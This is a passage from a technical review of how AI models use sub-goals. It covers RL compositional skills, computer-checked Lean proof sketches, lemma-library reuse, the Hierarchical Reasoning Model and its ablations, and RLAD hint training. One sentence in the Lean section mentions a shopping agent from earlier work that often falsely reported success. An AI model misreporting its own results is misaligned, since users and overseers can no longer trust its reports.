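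*OMEGA* (2025) found much less of this in math. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the models rarely solved problems that needed two of them together. The training set deliberately left out such problems, which made this a strict test of whether a model combines skills unprompted. On problems that called for a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

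The choice of training problems may explain part of the disagreement. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on tasks that combine skills improves performance on those tasks and the individual skills themselves, but that training on the individual skills alone may not be enough for the combined tasks.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes the most controlled of these tests, in which the researchers chose exactly which strategies a model knew beforehand. The problems used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where counting past 10 returns to 0. The researchers replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols that changed from problem to problem, to keep the model from relying on ordinary arithmetic.

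Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result, which is easier to find by working forwards. Others give the operations and the result and ask for the starting number, which is easier to find by working backwards. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3 in arithmetic modulo 11, the model can work backwards: 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 = −1, which is equivalent to 10. It could also work forwards by writing an equation for the unknown number and solving it.

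Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with two to five operations, then used GRPO on problems with six to nine.

| Strategies taught before GRPO | Accuracy on the longer problems after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 50% |
| Both, assigned at random | at least 95% |

Before GRPO, the third model had learned both strategies but chose between them more or less at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to work forwards on the first kind of problem and backwards on the second. It also reduced the mistakes the model made after choosing the right strategy. The models that had learned only one strategy didn't develop the other, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy appear in any of their experiments.

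This supports Venhoff and colleagues, but it contradicts Yuan and colleagues less than it seems to. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning makes models better at chaining several steps together. They classify this as improving an existing strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. Whether it counts as new depends on how "new" is defined.

Their negative result is also limited because the model was small, the arithmetic problems covered a narrow range, and each GRPO run lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. A large model trained for longer on varied problems might learn a strategy that this one did not.

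### Whether the written sub-goals do any work

None of these accuracy figures shows that a particular written sub-goal affects the solution. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examines which written steps matter, and Venhoff and colleagues cite it as evidence that individual sentences in a chain of thought have distinct functions. Venhoff and colleagues' own experiment with random categories comes closer to a causal test, because accuracy falls when they change the kind of step they push the model towards. But the experiment alters internal activity and targets broad kinds of step, many of them specific to calculation, so it can't show what happens when a model writes one sub-goal instead of another.

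Researchers could test whether a model's written sub-goals guide its later steps by replacing one valid sub-goal with another partway through a solution. They would need to have the model finish each version many times and compare the steps it takes, since both versions might usually lead to the right answer. It would also help to try an equally long replacement sentence that sets no sub-goal, because any change to the text can affect what follows.

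## Sub-goals in computer-checked proof, 2022–2026

Formal proof makes it clear whether a model has reached a sub-goal, which can be hard to tell in ordinary text. A formal proof uses the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that checks every step. Each sub-goal is an exact statement, and the proof assistant either accepts or rejects a proof of it.

### A proof with two gaps

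This Lean sketch is the outline of a proof that $10a \le 28a^2 + 1$ for every real number $a$:

```lean
theorem sketch (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ 28 * (a - 5/28)^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 28 * (a - 5/28)^2 = 28 * a^2 - 10 * a + 25/28 := by sorry
  linarith
```

The word `have` states and names a sub-goal, and `sorry` marks a gap that Lean temporarily accepts. The sub-goal `h1` is that 28 times a square is never negative, and `h2` multiplies the square out. Together they show that $28a^2 - 10a + 25/28$ is at least zero. The theorem follows because 25/28 is less than 1. `linarith`, a routine for simple inequalities, confirms this while both gaps are still open. Two other standard routines can fill the gaps, `positivity` for `h1` and `ring` for `h2`.

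An executor that works on such gaps can't wrongly report success, as Prasad and colleagues' shopping agent often did. A sketch can still contain a false sub-goal. If `h2` ended in 1 instead of 25/28, Lean would accept the sketch because the theorem would still follow, but nobody could fill the gap. Lean also accepts a finished proof with a sub-goal that no later step uses, so a checked proof guarantees that the theorem is true but not that every sub-goal in the plan helped prove it.

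### From borrowed sketches to trained ones

The example is a shortened version of one from Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, who used Isabelle. Their method has three stages:

1. A person or a language model drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical prose.
2. Codex, an OpenAI model for computer code, turns the draft into a formal sketch, after seeing three examples.
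3. An automated prover, which is a conventional search program, tries to fill each gap.

"Draft, Sketch, and Prove" tested its method on miniF2F, a set of formal problems mostly at the level of high-school competitions. The automated prover alone solved 20.9% of the 244 test problems. With sketches, it solved 39.3% when people had written the drafts and 38.9% when a language model had. Without any draft, the method solved 34.0%, so most of the gain came from the sketches. Some of the gain probably came from extra attempts, since Codex could write 100 sketches per problem.

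Codex learned to sketch only from the examples in its prompt. In April 2025, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a model on sub-goals that a large general-purpose model had written. They collected the training data as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reasons about a theorem in ordinary language and writes a Lean sketch in which every sub-goal ends in `sorry`.
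2. A seven-billion-parameter prover tries to fill each gap, and can assume the earlier sub-goals.
3. If it fills them all, the pieces make a complete proof.
4. The researchers keep the proofs of theorems that the small prover couldn't prove in one go, and attach DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to each.

This produced hundreds of examples. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of DeepSeek-V3 on these examples and on proofs without written reasoning, then applied GRPO. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't.

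During this training, the model's proofs often departed from the decomposition it had just written in its reasoning, even though plan and proof matched in the examples it had learned from. Ren and colleagues therefore added a second reward in the early steps, which penalised proofs that left out any planned sub-goal. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems, but give no figures.

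The finished model can write a proof immediately or reason first, depending on the prompt. PutnamBench, the harder of the two tests below, consists of problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates.

| Attempts per problem | miniF2F, proof only | miniF2F, reasoning first | PutnamBench, proof only | PutnamBench, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 61.9% | – | – |
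| 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% | 9 of 658 | 22 of 658 |
| 1,024 | 76.7% | 86.6% | 16 of 658 | 49 of 658 |
| 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% | – | – |

Reasoning before writing a proof takes about nine times as many tokens on miniF2F, so it's fairer to compare 1,024 attempts with reasoning to 8,192 without, which use roughly the same number of tokens. The reasoning mode still solves more problems, 86.6% compared with 78.3%. However, only the reasoning mode was trained with GRPO, so the difference may not be due to the plans.

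Training combined the planner and the executor in one model, but it's less clear that this model can do much more than the two could together. DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover had together solved 220 of miniF2F's 244 practice problems. The trained model made 8,192 attempts at each of the remaining 24, presumably the hardest, and solved two.

### Splitting again when a gap won't close

DeepSeek-V3 split each theorem once. Later systems split a sub-goal again if they can't prove it. The system in *Hilbert* (2025) uses essentially the same procedure that ADaPT used for tasks such as finding a mug. It first tries to prove a theorem directly. If that fails, a general-purpose model looks up relevant results in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and writes a proof sketch. The system then turns each gap in the sketch into a separate theorem and repeats the procedure on it.

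*MechMath* (2026) describes a system that starts from a failed proof instead. A program replaces the parts that Lean rejects with `sorry`, and each gap becomes a new sub-goal. The plan therefore depends partly on where the first attempt failed, which suits long proofs that can produce hundreds of error messages at once.

*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared several such systems, all running Claude Opus 4.8 with matched budgets. On a subset of PutnamBench, the model alone proved no theorems in 16 attempts, while a ReAct agent that alternated reasoning with Lean's feedback proved 35.0%. Hilbert proved 55.5%, and the paper's own system, which also splits theorems, proved 71.2%.

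Decomposition explains only part of the success of Ye and colleagues' system. The system solved an average of 32 out of 60 olympiad-level problems. It solved 11 when they removed its ability to decompose problems, and nine when they instead removed its ability to repair steps using Lean's error messages.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's results were the best published when it came out. On miniF2F, it is now slightly behind Goedel-Prover-V2, a model with a twentieth of the parameters. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists 92.2% for Goedel-Prover-V2 at the same 8,192 attempts.

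Scores on PutnamBench rose far more. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that had reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems by September 2026, less than a year and a half after DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658. One of the five, Aleph, uses about 18 lemmas per proof on average, takes about six hours per problem and costs about $74 per problem, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026).

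PutnamBench's problems date from 1962 to 2023, so models may have seen solutions to them in training. This was less likely for the 2025 competition. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that its system solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days. The system's proofs of the first three problems contain 23, 26 and 78 separate theorems. In May 2026, the recursive system in *MerLean-Prover* (2026) also proved all 12 Putnam problems, but it proved only 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, a harder test.

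### Counting how often lemmas return

A lemma is a proved statement that other proofs can use. Since it has a name and an exact wording, researchers can check whether later proofs reuse it by searching for it.

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system designed to build a shared library of reusable lemmas. One part uses the library to help prove theorems in Isabelle, while another adds lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more general. The library grew to 22,532 entries, many of which the paper describes as broadly applicable.

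Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked this against the system's published logs. They counted a lemma as reused if its exact text appeared in the solutions to at least two problems. Only 1,233 lemmas had been in the prompts that led to successful proofs, and the system had reused one of them, once. In case the system had reworded some lemmas, they also searched for the lemmas' names alone. Six names appeared in two solutions each, and none appeared in three.

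They then gave each problem its own library, so that lemmas from one problem couldn't be used in another. This version solved only one fewer problem than the original on a sample of 12.

The system might still have borrowed ideas from old lemmas without copying them. The same researchers tested this with newer models in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025). They scored each lemma by the share of its words that would have to be deleted or replaced for it to appear, in order, within a solution. A 20-word lemma that needs five such changes scores 0.25. Lemmas from the prompt often resembled part of one solution, but they were no more likely to resemble parts of two solutions than lemmas the system had written but never put in the prompt.

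LEGO-Prover's higher scores seem to have come from extra computation. With GPT-4o, it solved 29.3% of a sample of miniF2F problems, compared with 23.1% for Draft, Sketch, and Prove with the same number of attempts. But each of its attempts used about six times as much computation. When both methods were given the same amount, LEGO-Prover's score fell to 23.8%.

### Libraries that do get reused

Competition problems vary so much that they may offer few chances to reuse lemmas. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate lemma library for each field of mathematics. The system works through about 100 training theorems from one field and splits those it can't prove directly into sub-goals. It then groups similar sub-goals, has a language model propose more general lemmas for each group, and proves them. It discards lemmas it rarely uses, which keeps the library below 100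 lemmas. After several rounds, Zhang and colleagues tested the library on new theorems.

| Field | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Proofs that used a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

Even a single use of a lemma is a kind of transfer, because the lemmas came from other theorems. Repeated use is clear only for inequalities, where the system used each lemma 2.7 times on average, counting only lemmas it used at least once. The same average was 1.3 in number theory and 1.2 in combinatorics.

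The system proved 104 of 154 inequalities with the library and 55 without it. With a bigger library of lemmas that it hadn't grouped or refined, it proved only 53, which suggests that LEGO-Prover's problem was keeping too many specific lemmas. Zhang and colleagues note that the lemmas their system keeps are typically well-known theorems, so it seems better at selecting useful abstractions than at inventing them.

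Systems also reuse theorems when proving that software works correctly. *VeriBase* (2026) reports that 173 of 661 successful solutions cite a theorem from its library by full name. While solving a problem about the greatest number of people in a waiting room, the system added two theorems about the largest number in a list to the library. It later used both in a problem about covering as much of a line as possible with intervals. The model ran out of time on that problem without the library but finished in 213 seconds with it.

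Ye and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they gave a model eight related proofs from a library of 5,546 that it had written itself. Its success rate on 744 new theorems rose from 49.5% to 53.4%. Eight random proofs from the same library left it at 49.6%, so the related proofs helped because they were relevant. They emphasise that, over three runs, the model succeeded 351 times with the library where it had failed without it, usually without copying a proof. But the net gain was only about 87 successes, so the model must also have failed about 264 times where it had succeeded without the library, and many of the 351 were probably luck.

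Like Khot and colleagues' library of prompts, these libraries are files outside the model. But here language models wrote the lemmas and chose when to apply them, which makes the lemmas closer to lasting abstractions.

### Proofs of millions of lines

The largest AI-written proofs are now far bigger than any of these libraries. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the proof has about 17 million lines of Lean and no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. All of Mathlib has about 2.4 million lines. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves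 the hypothesis.

In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) studied reuse, rather than correctness, in four AI-written proof libraries of 0.7 to 6.5 million lines. They counted claims that are stated and proved inside a larger proof, like `h1` and `h2` in the sketch above. Other proofs can't use such a claim unless someone rewrites it as a separate lemma. The AI-written libraries had between 0.81 and 3.22 of these claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in Mathlib and two other human-written libraries.

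In two of the AI-written libraries, definitions and theorems that the library used exactly once made up more than half of the text, compared with 31% in Mathlib. The shares in the other two were 37% and 42%, similar to those in the smaller human-written libraries. The purpose of the proofs may explain part of the difference, since Mathlib's contributors also state many claims internally, about 0.89 per theorem, when they write one-off proofs outside the main library. But they mark only 3.3% of their definitions and theorems as private, meaning other files can't use them, compared with 14% to 37% in the AI-written libraries.

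## Networks with a hierarchy built in, 2025–2026

In a reasoning model, any hierarchy has to emerge within a single stream of text. In June 2025, researchers at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, tried building one into the network instead. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a slow module, meant for abstract planning, and a fast module, meant for detailed calculation. It has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles such as Sudoku. Unlike a language model, it takes in a grid and returns a completed one without writing any steps in between.

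In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call chain of thought a crutch because it relies on human-defined decompositions and a single misplaced step can derail it. They modeled their network, HRM, on the brain, where slower regions guide faster ones. HRM performed remarkably well for its size, but later experiments suggest that the hierarchy contributed little to its performance.

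### Two states at two speeds

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so a language model has to write more tokens to do more calculation. HRM instead runs the same layers many times.

It keeps two internal states, a fast one, $z_L$, and a slow one, $z_H$. For Sudoku, each state holds 512 numbers for each of the 81 cells. If $x$ is the puzzle in the same numerical form, the update rules are

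$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \qquad\qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$$

where $f_L$ and $f_H$ are separate transformers with four layers each. In the standard setting, a cycle has two fast updates and one slow one:

1. The fast module adds $z_L$, $z_H$ and $x$ together and passes the sum through its layers to get a new $z_L$.
2. It repeats this with the new $z_L$ and the same $z_H$.
3. The slow module adds $z_H$ to the latest $z_L$ and passes the sum through its own layers to get a new $z_H$.

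The fast state is meant to settle while $z_H$ stays fixed, and each new $z_H$ is meant to send it in a different direction. After two cycles, an output layer completes one pass by turning $z_H$ into a digit for every cell at once.

An outer loop then starts another pass from the current states, up to 16 passes in total. After each pass, a small extra layer estimates the value of stopping (the chance that the current answer is right) and the value of continuing. The loop ends when stopping has the higher value. In practice, these estimates mostly save time in training. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, point out that the released code doesn't use them in tests and almost always runs every pass. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 384 layers, although HRM stores only eight.

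HRM learns from puzzles with known solutions, and its parameters change after every pass. Tracing how each parameter affected the answer through all the earlier updates would take a lot of memory, so Wang and colleagues use a shortcut. They assume that the states have reached a fixed point $z^*$, where another update would change nothing. If $F$ is the complete update and $\theta$ the parameters, the exact effect at such a point is

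$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one and $I$ is the identity matrix. HRM's training replaces $(I-J)^{-1}$ with $I$, which amounts to looking only at the last update of each state.

### Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI

Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of HRM on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. A good solving program has to backtrack from 22 wrong guesses on average to solve one of their Sudoku puzzles. In the maze task, the model has to find the shortest route through a 30×30 grid, and that route is always more than 110 steps long.

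The third test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. The first version dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder tasks that often combine several rules.

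The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The last column is for o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

| | Transformer of the same size | HRM | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Mazes | 0.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0 | 40.3 | 34.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

HRM's nearly perfect Sudoku results came from training on 3.8 million puzzles, not on 1,000 examples as the paper's summary claims. When HRM was trained on 1,000 examples, a program made 1,000 variants of each puzzle, for instance by swapping digits, so the training set contained about a million puzzles. The comparison with o3-mini-high is also uneven, since o3-mini-high is a general-purpose model and HRM was trained specifically for each test.

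### Which part does the work

The same-size transformer in the table lacks HRM's fast and slow modules and makes one pass, while HRM makes up to 16. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI, tested these two differences separately.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 41% on the public tasks, 32% on a hidden set and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Some drop on the hidden set is normal because the two sets aren't matched for difficulty, though this drop is at the high end of that range. If HRM had only fitted the public tasks, its score could have fallen to about 10% or less.

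The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about five points of HRM without tuning, and matched it when both made only one pass. HRM does more computation per pass, which may explain part of the gap.

The outer loop made a much larger difference. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training with repeated passes. A network trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one during testing still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with only one.

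Ge and colleagues removed HRM's slow module and gave the fast one eight layers instead of four. This network did as well as HRM or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

HRM's ARC-AGI score also depends on training on the test tasks' examples. This is fair because the answers to the test grids stay hidden, but HRM learns each rule during training, by adjusting its parameters. In the test, it receives only a grid and a code that identifies the task, so it can't attempt a task that wasn't in its training data. When ARC Prize left out the 560 other training tasks and used only the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, HRM still scored 31%.

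ARC Prize concludes that learning from one task helps HRM little with another, but its own estimate suggests this may be overstated. It guesses that HRM would score about 21% if it trained on each task separately, as an earlier system did. If so, about half of HRM's 41% comes from learning across tasks. Even then, HRM wouldn't have learned a lasting abstraction, because it can't take on a new problem without more training.

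### A smaller network without the hierarchy

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives a simpler account of the two states, in which neither has to be more abstract than the other. The slow state is the current answer, since the output layer can turn it directly into a completed grid. The fast state is working memory. A network needs both to improve an answer repeatedly, because it would otherwise lose either its draft or the reasoning behind it.

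The Tiny Recursive Model follows this account. It has one two-layer network, which updates the working memory six times and then the answer once. The network can do both jobs because its input includes the puzzle only when it updates the working memory. With seven million parameters, the model solved 85.3% of the mazes, 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2, beating HRM on all three. Much larger models could do better, such as Grok 4, which scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists the work as the winner of its first-place paper award.

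Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one feature at a time and measured the effect on Sudoku.

| Network | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| With separate networks for the two jobs | 82.4% |
| With seven states | 77.6% |
| With one state | 71.9% |
| With HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

When trained with HRM's shortcut, the new model did hardly better than HRM, so most of its advantage on Sudoku came from tracing the effect of parameters through more of the updates. Two states seem to work better than one or seven, but giving each state its own network made the results worse. The version that scored 87.4% was adapted to small grids and solved no mazes. The version that did well on mazes and ARC-AGI solved 74.7% of the Sudoku puzzles.

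### Drafts, guesses and false solutions

These comparisons show which parts of HRM matter for its scores, but not how it solves a puzzle. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can solve very hard Sudoku puzzles but fail when only one cell is blank. On very easy puzzles, it sometimes found the answer early and then changed it to a wrong one. Its answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time, which violates the fixed-point assumption behind its training.

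On hard puzzles, the error usually stayed level for many passes and then dropped to zero in a single pass. In some failures, the states settled at a false fixed point, a wrong grid that further updates didn't change. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu found that the number of repeated digits in the grids between a false solution and the true one rose slightly before falling to zero, so a process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck. They conclude that HRM guesses a solution and tends to stay with the first stable one it reaches.

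A sudden improvement doesn't rule out reasoning, since a person stuck on a Sudoku may also finish quickly after finding one key digit. Another of Ren and Liu's results is harder to reconcile with the idea that HRM learned a general method. Swapping every 3 with every 7 doesn't change a puzzle's logic, and HRM's training included many such swaps. Yet a vote across nine versions of each puzzle with swapped digits raised accuracy from 54.5% to 73.2%, so HRM must often have solved one version of a puzzle and failed on another. Training on easier puzzles as well, and adding votes from ten saved copies of the network, raised accuracy to 96.9%.

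### What the two states hold

Wang and colleagues present some evidence that the two modules specialise. They measured how many dimensions each state uses with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation in one direction. Variation spread equally over ten directions gives a ratio of 10, and variation in a single direction gives 1. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one. Before training, both were near 41. Wang and colleagues note a similar pattern in the mouse brain, where higher regions use more dimensions, but they describe their evidence as correlational. A state that simply held draft answers to many different puzzles might also vary in many directions.

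Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested the states by changing them. They first compared HRM with recurrent transformers, which run repeatedly but have only one state. The best of these solved 51.4% of 500 Sudoku puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while a transformer that made a single pass solved at most 0.4%. The 51.4% somewhat overstates the recurrent transformer's performance, since it comes from the best of four points in training and the other three scored between 25% and 34%. Still, a network can evidently match HRM on Sudoku without a hierarchy.

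Rodrigues and Kang then replaced one of HRM's states with the same state from a different puzzle. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of correct Sudoku cells and the share of valid maze routes.

| State replaced | Sudoku, fifth pass | Sudoku, last pass | Mazes, fifth pass | Mazes, last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | −60.6 | −66.7 | −0.8 | −26 |
| Fast | −2.3 | −0.1 | −43.2 | between −43 and −56 |

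In Sudoku, swapping in a slow state from another puzzle pulled the output towards that puzzle and even overwrote some of the given digits, so the slow state holds the developing solution. In mazes, the developing route is mainly in the fast state, and the slow state matters most at the end, when the output layer reads it. Erasing the slow state in every pass still lowered the maze score by 32.5 points, compared with 8.5 for erasing the fast state, so the fast state is not enough on its own.

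The mazes also needed few passes. The share of valid routes rose from 24.7% after the first pass to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off at about 93%. Training seems to have put the solution wherever it was useful, which resembles the collapse that Liu warns of when a planner and an executor train together. If the slow module were a general planner, its role would probably stay much the same from one kind of puzzle to another.

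A state may also contain information that has no effect on the answer. A simple classifier could tell from either state, with about 88% accuracy, whether a Sudoku row contained a repeated digit. But erasing the direction the classifier relied on hurt the answers no more than erasing a random direction.

### The design applied to language

In May 2026 Sapient Intelligence applied the design to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about one billion parameters on 40 billion different tokens for about $1,500. Its fast and slow modules have 16 layers each. To predict each token, the model runs the fast module three times and the slow module once, then repeats that cycle. The model makes only one such pass, with no signal for when to stop.

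HRM-Text solved 84.5% of GSM8K, compared with 77.7% for Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which trained on nine trillion tokens. But Llama's training began with huge amounts of general text, while HRM-Text saw only questions or instructions with their responses, including many math problems. Some of the responses came from collections of reasoning models' output, with the long chains of thought removed. HRM-Text needed so little text partly because it learned from other models' answers, as in distillation.

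The developers also changed the training method. HRM-Text learns to predict the answer but not the question, and each part of the question can draw on every other part, including later ones. To separate the effects of these changes from those of the hierarchy, Wang and colleagues trained transformers with the same total computation. The scores are percentages, except for DROP, the test about facts in a paragraph. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

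| Network | Training | GSM8K | DROP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Predict everything | 48.4 | 38.2 | 40.6 |
| Transformer | Predict answers only | 69.8 | 54.2 | 47.7 |
| Transformer | Also read the question in both directions | 75.1 | 75.3 | 53.2 |
| HRM | Predict everything | 66.2 | 42.7 | 43.7 |
| HRM | Predict answers only | 79.9 | 62.4 | 50.6 |
| HRM | Also read the question in both directions | 84.5 | 82.2 | 60.7 |

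On GSM8K, the two training changes raised the transformer's score by about 27 points, and switching to the HRM architecture added another nine. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because HRM also runs its layers repeatedly and the transformer doesn't.

Networks that repeat their layers without separate fast and slow modules are a better control. On DROP, a simple looped transformer scored 76.2 and another looped design, RINS, scored 79.9, each using about as much computation as HRM. RINS achieved about two-thirds of HRM's seven-point gain over the ordinary transformer. The remaining 2.3 points could reflect the hierarchy or some other difference between the designs. DROP is also the only benchmark where Wang and colleagues found signs that overlap with the training data had helped HRM-Text, although the model still scored 81.1 on questions with no overlap.

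A comparison with the Tiny Recursive Model's single-module design suggests that having two modules also reduces computation. With 0.6 billion parameters each, HRM scored 78.4% on GSM8K and the single-module design scored 78.5%, but HRM used half as much computation because each of its steps runs only half of its parameters. All these controls come from HRM-Text's developers, who have an interest in the result.

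### Whether the high level plans

In these networks, "high level" describes how often a module runs. No experiment here shows that the slow module plans by choosing sub-goals for the fast module to carry out. In Sudoku, the slow state holds a draft of the whole solution. The language tests of HRM-Text compare overall scores, which can't show what the slow state contains.

Later models do show that the two modules aren't interchangeable. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) used the HRM-Text design for a 1.8-billion-parameter model of English and Danish. The change of training data raised the score on a programming test from zero for HRM-Text to 56.7% for the first version of Mimir. The researchers then changed how often the trained model ran each module, without retraining it. In the table, L is a run of the fast module and H is a run of the slow one.

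| Order of runs | Total runs | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| LLLH | 4 | 0.0% |
| LHLH | 4 | 46.6% |
| LLHLLH | 6 | 81.1% |
| LLLHLLLH, as in training | 8 | 86.7% |
| LLLLLHLLLLLH | 12 | 84.4% |
| LLLHLLLHLLLH | 12 | 0.5% |

The model tolerated changes in the number of fast runs but not in the number of slow ones. Its output comes from the slow state, so an extra slow run gives the output layer input it never received in training. This is a simpler explanation than the slow module controlling the fast one. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues conclude only that this model is specialised to two slow runs. With three, its average score on multiple-choice tests fell by only seven points.

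Training a new model for each schedule avoids this problem. Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoopVL*, using a model that also takes images as input. LHLH beat LLLH on all five of their tests, including by 65.1% to 60.4% on questions about charts. The two schedules use the same amount of computation, but LHLH runs both modules equally often, so a difference in speed can't explain its better scores. However, LLLH is a poor test of hierarchy because its slow state never gets back to the fast module. The full schedule, LLLHLLLH, scored 74.5% on the charts, but with twice the computation. The four schedules that Qian and colleagues trained did not include LHLHLHLH, which would match that computation without any difference in speed.

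## Reinforcement learning of explicit planners, 2025–2026

The slow module of an HRM holds a list of numbers that can't simply be read as a plan. Other researchers kept the plan in words and changed what training rewards. GRPO and HICRA reward a plan only according to the answer it appears in. If the plan is in a separate part of the output, or a separate model writes it, training can instead reward the plan for what the rest of the system achieves with it.

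### Rewarding a hint by the solver's success

In *RLAD* (October 2025), Qu, Singh and colleagues trained one model to write short hints for math problems and another to solve the problems with them. The hints, which they call reasoning abstractions, can be techniques, useful facts or warnings about common mistakes, but they must not give away the answer.

One problem asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The proposer, the model that writes the hints, suggested describing each divisor by its exponents. A set of divisors has least common multiple $N$ if, for every prime, the largest exponent in the set equals that prime's exponent in $N$. Since $2025 = 3^4 \cdot 5^2$, the solver concluded that the subset needs a divisor containing $3^4$ and a divisor containing $5^2$, which may be the same one. The rest is counting. Of the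 15 divisors, 12 lack $3^4$, 10 lack $5^2$ and 8 lack both, so the number of suitable subsets is

$$2^{15} - 2^{12} - 2^{10} + 2^{8} = 27{,}904$$

out of 32,768, a probability of 109/128.

The abstraction also included a small worked example, which is wrong. It lists four combinations of exponents, but no selection from them has the required least common multiple. The solver used the general description, which is correct. A reward based on the solver's success penalises such a mistake only if it misleads the solver.

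Training has five steps:

1. A Qwen3 model attempts each training problem, and OpenAI's o4-mini summarises the attempts as abstractions.
2. A weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, tries the problems with and without each abstraction. The researchers keep the abstractions that raise its success rate without revealing the answer.
3. They fine-tune the proposer on these abstractions.
4. The proposer writes new abstractions, and the solver attempts the problems with them. The reward for an abstraction is the solver's average success, so one that leads to six right answers in eight attempts earns 0.75.
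5. The solver trains on its own attempts with a variant of GRPO, first on easy problems and then on harder ones.

A solver trained like this could learn to ignore the abstractions. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues mixed in problems without abstractions and set the reward for those attempts to zero, even when the answer was right. The solver started as Qwen3-1.7B.

### What the abstractions add

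The table gives accuracy in percent on two competitions and on a set of hard problems held out from training.

| | AIME 2025 | Hard problems | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solver, no abstraction | 33.75 | 20.21 | 86.41 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no abstraction | 37.92 | 21.67 | 86.41 |
| RLAD, no abstraction | 38.04 | 23.54 | 87.25 |
| RLAD, average over four abstractions | 42.45 | 24.84 | 88.35 |
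| RLAD, best of four abstractions | 48.33 | 35.54 | 91.72 |

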